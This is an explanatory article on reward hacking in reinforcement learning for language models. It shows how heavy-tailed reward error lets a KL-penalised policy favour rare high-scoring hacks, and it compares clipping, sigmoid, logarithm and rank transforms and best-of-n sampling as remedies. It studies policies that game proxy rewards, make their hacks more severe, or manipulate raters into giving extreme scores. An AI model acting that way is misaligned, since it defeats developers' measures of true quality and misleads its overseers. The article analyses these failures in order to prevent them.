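# Bounded, clipped and transformed rewards as a remedy for heavy-tailed reward error

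## How rare, very high rewards mislead a trained policy

In reinforcement learning, a system called the policy produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each output a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more common. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use this method once a model has learnt to predict text. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The second model's scores then serve as the reward for training the language model.

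Developers want answers that are true or useful, but those qualities are hard to judge at the scale of training, so they train on a measure that is easier to obtain. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists the usual sources of this measure: human annotations, labels from other AI systems, and programs that check answers automatically. The proxy reward, U, is the score on which the policy trains. The true value, V, is how good the output is by the designers' own standard. The error, X, is the difference between them, X = U − V. A hack is an output that scores high on the proxy because of error and has little or no true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites an old example, in which an agent learned to reach a high score in a racing video game without completing the course.

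The base policy, π₀, is the model before this optimisation, and rarity is measured relative to it. A one-in-a-million output is one that π₀ produces once in a million draws. Reward models learn from outputs much like those of π₀, and their scores are most reliable on such outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review from a statistical standpoint, notes that accurate predictions on the training distribution do not guarantee accuracy once the optimised policy has moved to a different distribution.

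Developers therefore charge the policy for moving. They measure the movement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where π is the trained policy and the sum runs over all outputs y to a given prompt. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree everywhere. It grows only with the logarithm of rarity, which matters for everything below: a policy that always gives one particular output has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats if that output had a base probability of one in a hundred, and of 13.8 nats if it had one in a million. Experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in 2023, which Kwa and colleagues cite in support of the practice, found that true performance starts to fall once the KL divergence grows too large.

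### What the KL penalty selects

Training with a KL penalty aims to maximise

E[U] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where E[U] is the average proxy reward under the trained policy and β, the KL coefficient, is the weight on the penalty. In the textbook account of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), β "prices movement away" from the base policy. A smaller β means a cheaper departure and so a stronger optimisation.

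This problem has an exact solution. Multiply each output's base probability by exp(U/β), then divide by the total so that the probabilities again sum to one:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(U(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(U(y)/β).

Statisticians call the operation exponential tilting. A short proof, close to the one that Dymetman (2026) gives in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, runs as follows. From the definition of π*, log(π/π₀) equals log(π/π*) + U/β − log Z for any policy π. Average both sides over π, multiply by β and rearrange:

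E[U] − β · KL(π‖π₀) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is never positive, because a KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the unique best policy. The argument works only if Z is finite, which is always true when there are finitely many outputs or the reward has an upper limit.

Real training only approximates this optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that widely used algorithms such as PPO and GRPO optimise surrogate objectives instead of the exact one. The formula is still the best guide to the direction in which the penalised objective pushes the policy.

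For two outputs a and b, the ratio of their new probabilities is the ratio of their old ones times exp((U(a) − U(b))/β), where U is the reward. Each extra β points of reward multiply an output's probability relative to the other's by about 2.7, whether the points come from quality or from error. An output that starts a million times rarer than another becomes more common than it once its reward is more than about 13.8β points higher.

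### Heavy and light tails

Whether such leads are likely depends on how fast the tail of the reward distribution falls, meaning how fast very high rewards become rare. Tails are classified by comparison with the exponential distribution, for which the probability of exceeding x is exp(−ax) for some fixed a > 0. A distribution is light-tailed if its probability of exceeding x falls at least as fast as some exponential, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than every exponential, however small a is. *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, contrasts height with wealth. Human height is approximately normal and therefore light-tailed. Most American men are within 10 inches of the average of 5 feet 9 inches. Wealth differs between people by orders of magnitude, and its standard model is the heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, whose tail falls as a power of x. An exponential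 quantity with mean 1 exceeds 20 about twice in a billion draws, while a Pareto quantity with tail 1/x² exceeds 20 once in 400 draws.

Nair and colleagues also give an equivalent definition, in which a quantity X is heavy-tailed exactly when the average of exp(sX) is infinite for every s > 0. When X is the proxy reward and s = 1/β, this average is the total Z in the formula for the tilted policy above. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, Z is therefore infinite for every β, and no best policy exists because the penalised objective can rise without limit, however heavily the developers weight the KL penalty.

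### A higher mean for almost no KL divergence

Kwa and colleagues show how this happens by constructing an example from a heavy-tailed reward distribution with a finite mean, which they set to zero for convenience. They choose a constant c and a threshold t larger than c. They then scale up the part of the distribution above t until its total probability is c/t, and scale down the part below t so that the probabilities still sum to 1. The shape of the distribution on each side of t stays the same.

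The base policy had very little probability above t, so the probability moved there is close to c/t. Since every reward there exceeds t, the mean rises by at least about (c/t) × t = c.

The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/F(t)), where F(t) is the base probability of a reward above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than any positive multiple of t. So for any a > 0, however small, this bound is less than (c/t) · at = ac once t is large enough. As t grows, the KL divergence therefore goes to zero while the mean keeps its gain. Since c was arbitrary, the gain can be arbitrarily large.

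The construction fails for light tails because log(1/F(t)) then grows at least in proportion to t. This growth cancels the factor of 1/t, so the KL divergence never drops below roughly ac for some fixed a. The table applies the construction with c = 5 to the Pareto and exponential distributions above.

| Threshold t | New probability of a reward above t | KL divergence, Pareto | KL divergence, exponential |
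|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.26 nats | 4.80 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.005 nats | 5.00 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0.00007 nats | 5.00 nats |

In the Pareto column, the mean rises by about 10 in every row (the average Pareto reward above t is 2t), while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. In the exponential column, the mean rises by 5 and the KL divergence stays near 5 nats. Exponential tilting would achieve the same rise with about 3.2 nats, the minimum for any policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in general, a bound on the KL divergence bounds the mean under a light-tailed distribution, and the mean returns to its base value as the divergence goes to zero.

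The second theorem also shows that if V is light-tailed under the base policy and the errors make U heavy-tailed, a policy with a KL divergence near zero can have an enormous average U, but its average V cannot exceed the base policy's in the limit. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. The result does not require error and value to be independent. It also applies to language models, because one can multiply the probability of each complete text by a factor that depends only on its reward, then compute the next-word probabilities that produce texts with those new probabilities.

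El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reach a related conclusion by studying how the correlation between goal and measure changes as optimisation proceeds. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure.

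These proofs show that bad policies with high scores exist, but training may not find one. Kwa and colleagues describe the low-KL policies as one of several kinds that score well. They think training is more likely to increase both reward and KL divergence, in which case true value might increase too. There is also disagreement about whether a bad low-KL policy could be detected. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online write-up of the same result, warns that such a policy matches the base policy nearly all the time, so an observer who saw only its actions could hardly tell the two apart. A commenter replied that a reward large enough to reshape a policy must appear during training, where anyone looking for outliers would catch it. This reply is strong for current methods, provided someone looks. It would be weaker if a policy could work out the scoring rule and produce a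 very high-scoring output it had never tried in training.

### One prompt, three outputs

A small example makes the arithmetic visible. For one prompt the base policy has three possible outputs. The ordinary answer has probability 0.989999 and scores U = 0 with V = 0. The good answer has probability 0.01 and scores U = 3 with V = 3, so its reward is exactly right. The hack has probability 0.000001, one in a million, and scores U = 30 with V = 0. The tilting formula gives the best policy at each KL coefficient:

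| β | Ordinary | Good | Hack | Mean U | Mean V | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base policy | 99.0% | 1.00% | 0.0001% | 0.03 | 0.030 | 0 |
| 10 | 98.7% | 1.35% | 0.002% | 0.04 | 0.040 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 2.62% | 2.12% | 0.71 | 0.078 | 0.20 |
| 2.5 | 83.5% | 2.80% | 13.7% | 4.20 | 0.084 | 1.51 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 1.04% | 76.0% | 22.8 | 0.031 | 9.95 |
| 1 | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% | over 99.9999% | 30.0 | under 0.000001 | 13.8 |

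Gentle optimisation helps a little. Lowering β from 10 to 3 makes the good answer more common and nearly doubles mean true value, from 0.040 to 0.078. The gain peaks near β = 2.6, where the good answer makes up about 2.8% of outputs, and shrinks as β falls further. The hack becomes as common as the ordinary answer when exp(30/β) equals the ratio 0.989999/0.000001, at β = 30/13.8, or about 2.17. Below that, it is the most common output. Below about 1.99, the policy has a lower mean true value than the initial policy, although its mean proxy reward is hundreds of times higher.

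The good answer is not the most common output at any β. It overtakes the ordinary answer only when β is below about 0.65, and by then nearly all of the policy's outputs are the hack. Without the hack, the same reward would work well, because the good answer would make up 80% of the outputs at β = 0.5.

The KL penalty favours the hack because raising mean proxy reward by 0.3 requires a KL divergence of 0.08 nats through the hack and 0.17 nats through the good answer.

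The reward also doesn't look faulty before training. The hack adds 0.00003 to the average error on base-policy outputs, and a reviewer who read 10,000 of them would have about a 1% chance of seeing it. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a general version of this problem. Its model has one good output and many bad ones, which together have a small base probability ε, and a judge that scores every bad output γ points above the good one. The judge's average error on base-policy samples is of the order of ε, but after training the bad outputs are together more probable than the good one if β is below γ/log((1 − ε)/ε). (The paper's β is the reciprocal of the one used here.) With γ = 30 and ε one in a million, this threshold is again 2.17. The paper also proves that expert labels on base-policy samples leave most of the errors uncorrected unless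 there are extremely many labels, because the samples so rarely include a bad output.

### Heavy tails in a finite set

The rewards of three outputs cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because the largest is 30 and any quantity with an upper limit is light-tailed. The same holds for every real language model. Its texts have a maximum length and a fixed vocabulary, so there are finitely many possible texts, and their rewards have a maximum. Z is therefore always finite, and a best policy always exists.

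Falling outside the strict definition therefore gives no protection in practice. Kwa and colleagues call a reward or error effectively heavy-tailed if it takes sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. Under an exponential distribution, each further point of reward makes an output rarer by a constant number of nats, while under a heavy-tailed one the rarity per point falls towards zero. The three-output example shows a similar fall on a small scale. The good answer has 4.6 nats of rarity for 3 points, or about 1.5 per point, while the hack has 13.8 nats for 30 points, or less than 0.5 per point.

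How often learned rewards are heavy-tailed is an open question, but the first measurements were reassuring. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 texts generated by the chat model Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were approximately normal. They also scored 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that such models process). The distribution of those scores was approximately normal for a smaller reward model based on Pythia 1.4B and ambiguous for Starling. An automated search for high-scoring strings also turned up nothing dangerous. A policy that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in mean reward. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and both reward models are small by 2026 standards.

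Other kinds of reward are more worrying. The online write-up mentions agents that exploit a physics simulator to reach values thousands of times larger than normal. It also mentions human or AI raters using an unbounded scale, whom a policy might manipulate into writing down an extremely high number. If an agent's reward were its wealth, that reward would be heavy-tailed from the start.

The write-up proposes two remedies. One replaces the KL penalty with a cap on how much more likely the trained policy can make any action than the base policy does. The other keeps the penalty and bounds the reward, which Kwa and colleagues state prevents catastrophic Goodhart. Developers can bound the reward by clipping scores at a limit, passing them through a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends) or replacing them with ranks. A logarithm compresses high scores without strictly bounding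 them. None of these changes affects how good an output actually is. Under any strictly increasing transformation, the hack in the example still scores highest of the three outputs, but its 27-point lead over the good answer shrinks. The trained policy then favors the hack over the good answer only if the remaining gap, divided by β, makes up for the hack's base probability being 10,000 times smaller.

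## What a bounded reward guarantees, and for which optimisers

Kwa and colleagues use their theorem on light tails to show that a light-tailed or bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. That theorem is about the reward the policy trains on, so developers also need to know something about the error before they can conclude anything about true value.

### From a bounded error to a bound on value

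Suppose the error X always lies within an interval of length R. Since V = U − X, the policy's gain in true value over the base policy equals its gain in proxy reward minus the rise in average error:

E_π[V] − E_π₀[V] = (E_π[U] − E_π₀[U]) − (E_π[X] − E_π₀[X]).

The average error can rise only if training moves probability from outputs with a small error to outputs with a larger one. The total variation distance, TV, is the amount of probability that has to move to turn π₀ into π. Moving all of it from the lowest possible error to the highest would raise the average by R·TV, so the rise is never more than that. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that TV is at most √(KL/2). Therefore

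true gain ≥ proxy gain − R·√(KL/2).

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses the same inequality to bound the gain in the reward itself by √(2M²·KL), where M is the reward's largest absolute value. A quantity with range R that is centred on zero has M = R/2, which gives R·√(KL/2) again. Mroueh considers boundedness unrealistic for learned rewards, because a reward model usually ends in a linear layer whose output is unbounded, and so also proves a version for light tails. If the reward's tails fall at least as fast as those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the bound is σ√(2·KL). If the error's tails meet the same condition, σ√(2·KL) replaces R·√(KL/2) as the bound on the error.

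With R = 1, the allowance for error is 0.1 at 0.02 nats and 1 at 2 nats. Turning a fair coin into one that lands heads 60% of the time produces a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats. If the error is 1 higher on heads than on tails, this change raises the average error by 0.1, so the bound is nearly exact in this case. At 2 nats the allowance equals the whole range of the error. The average could not rise by more than that anyway, so the KL divergence adds no information.

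The bound is much too pessimistic about rare errors. At 0.02 nats, a policy can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million output to at most about 0.3%, whereas the coin gained ten percentage points. The worst case is an error that the base policy already makes often, such as a long-winded answer that the reward model overrates.

A more serious limitation is that a bounded scale does not by itself guarantee any improvement, however small the divergence. If the proxy reward has range S, its gain is at most S·TV, by the same argument as for the error. The guaranteed true gain is therefore at most (S − R)·TV, which is positive only when the error has a narrower range than the reward. Suppose that U and V both lie between 0 and 1 and that developers know nothing else. The error can then range from −1 to 1, so R = 2 and S = 1, and the inequality never guarantees a gain. Mean true value still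 cannot fall by more than √(KL/2), because V has range 1.

A quality score from 0 to 10 that is never more than half a point wrong has S = 10 and R = 1. If a policy raises its mean score by 0.4 at 0.02 nats, its true gain is at least 0.3. This guarantee depends on the score being accurate to within half a point on every output, including those nobody has checked, and very little on the scale's upper limit.

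Recent theory relies on assumptions of the same type. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for learning with a KL penalty when the model's error is bounded at every point and the noise is light-tailed, and leaves heavy-tailed settings to future work. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) does not require the error to be bounded at every point. For a true reward between 0 and 1, it bounds the error in a policy's estimated value by a policy-dependent coefficient times the square root of the reward model's training error.

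The coefficient can be very large. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a bound of this form, in which the coefficient is the square root of the base-policy average of (π/π₀)². If a hack has an error of 1 and a base-policy probability of one in a million, and every other output has no error, the root-mean-square error on base-policy outputs is 0.001. For a policy that always produces the hack, the coefficient is 1,000, so the bound is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, the full range of the error.

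### How far optimisation moves a policy

Best-of-n is convenient for comparison because its divergence has a formula. Mroueh proves that this divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats, with equality when the outputs' scores have a continuous distribution, so that ties do not occur.

To find the total variation (TV) distance between the base policy and best-of-n, we rank all base-policy outputs from 0 to 1 by score. A single draw ranks above u with probability 1 − u, and the best of n draws does so with probability 1 − uⁿ. TV is the largest value of the difference, u − uⁿ. The table gives both allowances for an error of range 1.

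| n | KL divergence | Allowance from KL | Allowance from TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 nats | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 2.05 nats | 1 (no information) | 0.81 |
| 100 | 3.62 nats | 1 (no information) | 0.95 |

Keeping the best of 20 answers is a mild form of optimisation, yet its KL divergence from the base policy is already large enough to make the KL guarantee vacuous. Reinforcement learning tends to diverge further. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that it needed a larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same reward, and that the divergence grew throughout training. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, but it did not measurably improve the score from the larger reward model that stood in for human judgement.

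The divergence in the bound is for the complete output, so it is the sum of the average divergences at each token. A policy that drifts by 0.01 nats per token reaches 2 nats after 200 tokens, or a few short paragraphs. To stay at 0.02 nats over the same length, it could drift by only 0.0001 nats per token.

The same KL divergence can also have different effects in different runs. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) tracked KL divergence while training language models of three sizes to write summaries. Some runs had a KL penalty, and others had a bonus for varied outputs. At similar divergences, the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters trained stably, while the one with 2.8 billion severely overoptimised. Each setting had a single run, so chance may explain part of the difference, but the result fits the theory. KL divergence measures how far the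 policy has moved, but the outcome also depends on which outputs it has moved towards.

Developers could insist on a divergence small enough for the guarantee to mean something, but this would cost them most of the possible improvement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model each possible response as having a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy learns about these rewards from M comparisons between pairs of responses and may diverge from the base policy by at most K nats. Its true gain is then at most

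σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. At K = 0.02 this is 0.2σ. The paper advises a budget of about log(pM), beyond which there is a risk of overoptimisation. Its largest experiment used 300,000 comparisons. If p were 1%, this rule would give a budget of 8 nats and a possible gain of 4σ, twenty times as much.

The formula holds for every policy that learns from the comparisons, however it turns them into a reward, so transforming the reward cannot raise the limit. Although the model is simple, its predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variance in performance in experiments where a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences and models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters served as proxies. The worst-case bound therefore gives no protection at divergences where optimisation is worth doing, and any benefit of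 a bounded reward there must come from how it changes the policy's choice of outputs.

### When the true value can exceed the ceiling

Kwa and colleagues also prove a more hopeful theorem. If X and V are light-tailed and independent and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's mean true value grows without limit as β goes to zero. Developers cannot satisfy these conditions by bounding the reward, because bounding breaks one of them.

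Let the transformed reward have a ceiling c. Its error is the transformed reward minus V, which is at most c − V. If c = 3, the error is at most −7 for an output with V = 10 and at most −97 for one with V = 100. The error of the bounded reward therefore depends on V even if the error of the original reward did not, so the theorem no longer applies. Its conclusion also cannot hold in general, because a policy gains no reward from choosing the better of two outputs that both score c.

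The paper's example is a stock-trading agent whose reward is its profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and the extreme values are real gains and losses. If developers squeeze the profits into a bounded interval, they introduce an error into a reward that had none, because the agent then has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

With clipping, as β goes to zero, the tilted policy drops every output that scores below c and keeps the rest in their base-policy proportions. Its mean true value tends to the average V among base-policy outputs with U ≥ c. This limit is the same as drawing from the base policy until an output passes a score threshold, which Kwa and colleagues analyse separately. They prove that if X is independent of V and heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than usual), and V has much lighter tails, the average V of the outputs above the threshold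 returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. So if the ceiling is too high and β is small, the mean true value ends up about where it would with no ceiling.

All of these theorems rely heavily on independence, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to fail in practice. They also show that it is not enough to replace independence with the natural weaker condition that the error is light-tailed and unbiased at every level of V. Suppose V is normal with standard deviation 1. When V is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 2, and otherwise it is exactly zero. This error meets the weaker condition, but very high scores come almost entirely from the noisy middle group, because an error of six points is far more common than a true value of six. The paper gives the limit of the average V as 0. It should be 1, since within the middle group an output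 with V near 1 needs a slightly smaller error to reach a high score. In either case, the average stays finite while the score grows without limit.

The problem can remain even if V itself has a ceiling. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that knows its environment perfectly and picks the policy that maximises a proxy for the true reward, which always lies between −1 and 1 for any outcome. Under the paper's conditions, this agent does much worse than the best policy that anyone could choose without knowing the environment or the true reward, unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. For example, a robot that runs on an untrained neural network falls over and harms nobody, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange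 the world to do so.

The argument depends on how many bits of information the proxy carries about the true reward. A transform of the proxy's score, such as a sigmoid or a logarithm, cannot add any, so it leaves the problem unchanged. Limiting the agent's capability does help, and in the paper's model the right limit both prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. The setting is extreme, since no real agent knows its environment perfectly, but it shows that bounding the reward does not replace limiting optimisation.

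### Bounding each output or bounding the average

Developers can apply a sigmoid σ to each output's score and then average, which gives E[σ(U)], or average the scores first and then apply the sigmoid, which gives σ(E[U]). Both produce a number between 0 and 1, but only the per-output version helps against heavy tails.

Kwa and colleagues consider a policy that maximises σ(E[U]) with a KL penalty. They conclude that if U is heavy-tailed and the true value V is light-tailed, every near-optimal policy has a mean true value close to the base policy's. When U is heavy-tailed, some policy has an enormous E[U] at almost no divergence, so the objective σ(E[U]) − β·KL can come arbitrarily close to 1. Since the sigmoid never exceeds 1, any policy whose objective is within δ of 1 must have a KL penalty of at most δ. A near-optimal policy therefore has a divergence close to zero, and so small a divergence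 barely changes the mean of a light-tailed V.

In the earlier Pareto example, giving rewards above a million a total probability of 0.0005% raised the mean from 2 to about 12 with almost no divergence. This raises the sigmoid of the average from 0.88 to 0.99999, close to its maximum of 1. Other changes to the policy can therefore add almost nothing, even though its outputs are the same as before on all but about one draw in 200,000.

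If the sigmoid is applied to each output, those rare draws score at most 1 each, so together they add at most 0.000005 to the average. To raise E[σ(U)] by g, the policy must move a probability of at least g. By Pinsker's inequality, this requires a KL divergence of at least 2g², however large the rare values of U are. A gain of 0.1 therefore needs at least 0.02 nats.

In a toy model from the same paper, an AI system can adjust the true quality of its answers, the frequency of its hacks, and their severity, which is the size of the reward error on each hack. If developers hold the KL divergence fixed, as some training schemes do by adjusting β automatically, the system can increase its reward by making its hacks more severe while lowering either their frequency or the quality of its other answers. Once the average reward is large, lowering quality reduces the reward much less than lowering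 frequency does, so quality falls. A ceiling on the reward for each output limits severity. Past that limit, the system can increase its reward only through better answers or more frequent hacks, and more frequent hacks increase the divergence.

### Optimisers that use only the order of scores

A policy trained with a KL penalty responds to the size of the reward, because each output's new probability depends on exp(U/β). Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, because it keeps the highest-scoring output whether it leads by 0.01 or by 27. A score threshold also uses only order. If developers accept outputs with U ≥ t, they accept the same outputs after replacing U with f(U) and t with f(t), for any strictly increasing function f.

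An order-preserving transform has no effect on best-of-n or on a threshold. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) proves that, without ties, the best of n outputs beats a fresh base-policy output with probability n/(n + 1), and that its KL divergence from the base policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, whatever the reward's scale.

In the three-output example, the base policy produces the hack once in a million draws. Best-of-n picks it whenever it appears among the n draws, so the probability of picking it is 1 − 0.999999ⁿ.

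| n | Ordinary | Good | Hack | Mean V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.0001% | 0.03 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 63.4% | 0.01% | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99.9% | 0.10% | 3.00 |
| 100,000 | 0% | 90.5% | 9.5% | 2.71 |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 36.8% | 63.2% | 1.10 |
| 10,000,000 | 0% | 0.005% | 99.995% | 0.0001 |

At n = 1,000,000, the hack appears among the draws, and so wins, with probability 63%. The probability is the same after a logarithm, a sigmoid or a conversion to ranks, because these transformations preserve the order of the scores. Clipping does not, because it is not strictly increasing. With a limit at 3, the hack ties with about 10,000 good answers among the million draws, so an optimiser that breaks ties at random picks it only about once in 10,000 attempts.

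For moderate n, best-of-n does far better on this example than KL-penalised training does on the raw reward. The good answer is the most common output for every n from 69 to about 693,000, whereas under the KL penalty its share is at most 2.8% for any β. Best-of-1,000 has a divergence of 4.6 nats and a mean true value of almost exactly 3. Best-of-n picks the highest-reward sample regardless of the margin, so the hack affects the result only when it is among the n samples.

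The actual divergences are also lower than the formula suggests. At n = 1,000,000 the formula gives 12.8 nats, but the true figure is 9.8 because the three-output example has many ties. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) describes the formula as only an upper bound and gives an example in which the divergence levels off at log 2 (about 0.69 nats) as n grows. According to the BoNBoN paper, the formula should be almost exact for a real language model, which has a vast number of possible outputs.

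In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of reward size. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on scores from a small proxy reward model. They used a stronger reward model, which took no part in training, to stand in for true value. In some runs they first raised the absolute value of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which preserves the order of all outputs but makes the tails much heavier. With a KL penalty, the relation between reward and divergence became unstable, and the stronger model's score no longer rose steadily with the proxy's. A penalty based on higher-order Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an output's probability more heavily than KL does, gave smoother results.

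The ranking was the same in every run, so the sizes of the rewards alone must have caused the problem. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so it would have made the same choices at every power. The heavy tails were artificial and the models were small, so the experiment shows that this mechanism can occur, but not how often it does in practice.

The same paper proves that the average proxy reward of best-of-n grows only as a power of log n, even for a family of heavy-tailed rewards, and concludes that best-of-n does not suffer severe catastrophic Goodhart. But slow growth in the proxy reward does not protect V if that growth comes from error. In the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the post's author expects best-of-n to behave like a score threshold. Optimisation would then yield no more true value than the base policy when error and value are independent and the error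 has clearly heavier tails. The author also calls independence "pretty unrealistic", so this describes a possible failure, not a forecast. If it does go wrong, no order-preserving transform can help, and Kwa and colleagues' claim about bounded rewards does not extend to this kind of optimiser.

Some optimisers fall between those that use only the order of rewards and those that also use their size. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a method that draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward divided by a temperature. As the temperature goes to zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n, which uses only order. As n grows at a fixed temperature, the method approaches the exponentially tilted policy, and its divergence from that policy shrinks in proportion to 1/n. An order-preserving transform of the reward would have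 no effect on ordinary best-of-n but a large effect on the tilted policy.

Developers can also make KL-penalised training depend only on the order of the scores by transforming them first. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces each score with its position in the distribution of base-policy scores, a number between 0 and 1. Any strictly increasing transform of the original reward leaves these positions unchanged, so the reward's raw scale does not affect training.

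### Five scales for the same three outputs

With a KL penalty, the choice of scale matters. For the good answer to be the most common output under a transformed reward f(U), it must become more likely than the ordinary answer and remain more likely than the hack. These two conditions give a range of suitable values of β for each scale.

Take f(U) = log(1 + U). The three rewards become 0 for the ordinary answer, log 4 = 1.386 for the good one and log 31 = 3.434 for the hack. By the tilting formula, the good answer is more common than the ordinary one when

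0.01 · exp(1.386/β) > 0.989999.

Dividing by 0.01 and taking logarithms gives 1.386/β > 4.595, so β must be below 0.302. The good answer is more common than the hack when

0.01 · exp(1.386/β) > 0.000001 · exp(3.434/β).

The good answer starts out 10,000 times as common as the hack, and log 10,000 is 9.210. The hack's lead on the new scale is 3.434 − 1.386 = 2.048. The condition is 2.048/β < 9.210, so β must be above 0.222.

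At β = 0.26, inside this range, the weights before normalisation are 0.990 for the ordinary answer, 0.01 × 206.8 = 2.068 for the good one and 0.000001 × 544,500 = 0.545 for the hack. They add up to 3.603, so the policy gives the ordinary answer 27.5% of the time, the good answer 57.4% and the hack 15.1%. The mean true value is 1.72, compared with a best possible 0.084 on the raw scale.

The same two conditions give the other rows of the table. Rank here means the share of base-policy outputs that score no higher.

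| Scale | Ordinary | Good | Hack | β for which the good answer is most common | Largest share of good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw U | 0 | 3 | 30 | none | 2.8% |
| log(1 + U) | 0 | 1.386 | 3.434 | 0.222 to 0.302 | 57.5% |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.953 | just below 1 | 0.0051 to 0.098 | 99.95% |
| Rank | 0.989999 | 0.999999 | 1 | 0.00000011 to 0.0022 | 99.99% |
| Clipped at 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | every β below 0.653 | approaches 99.99% |

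The absolute values of β mean little, because multiplying a reward by ten multiplies its whole range of β by ten. The ratio of the upper end to the lower end matters, since it is the margin for error in setting β. This ratio is about 1.4 for the logarithm, 19 for the sigmoid and about 20,000 for ranks. The range for clipping at 3 has no lower end, because the hack has no lead left for a small β to magnify.

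The raw scale fails because the hack's lead over the good answer is nine times the good answer's lead over the ordinary one. A suitable β exists only if this ratio is below 9.210/4.595, or about 2. The ratio is 1.5 on the logarithmic scale, which is only just low enough, and 0.1 on the sigmoid scale. In the limit, 9.210 is the logarithm of the good answer's probability divided by the hack's under the base policy, and 4.595 is the logarithm of the ordinary answer's probability divided by the good answer's. If the base policy produces hacks more often than good answers on a prompt, none of these scales has a suitable β.

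## Clipping and where to put the limit

Of the five scales, clipping allowed the widest range of β because its limit of 3 was exactly the good answer's score, which developers seldom know in advance.

A hard clip replaces every score above a limit c with c itself:

f(U) = min(U, c).

A two-sided clip adds a lower limit b, giving f(U) = max(b, min(U, c)). Scores between the limits don't change. All outputs that score c or more receive the same reward, so with c = 3, scores of 3, 30 and 3 million all become 3. A sigmoid or a logarithm makes the differences between such scores smaller but doesn't remove them.

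The upper limit alone prevents catastrophic Goodhart, because it keeps Z, the total in the tilting formula, at or below exp(c/β), however heavy the lower tail is. Lower limits have a different use, which is clear from the history of clipping.

### One learning rate for every Atari game

Clipping became standard in reinforcement learning through video games, for reasons unrelated to reward error. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes agents that learned seven Atari 2600 games with the same network design and training settings. The reward was the change in the game's score, but during training the researchers set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, and left zeros unchanged. The better-known 2015 version of the method, called DQN (deep Q-network), clipped rewards to between −1 and 1. Atari scores are whole numbers, so the two rules give the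 same result.

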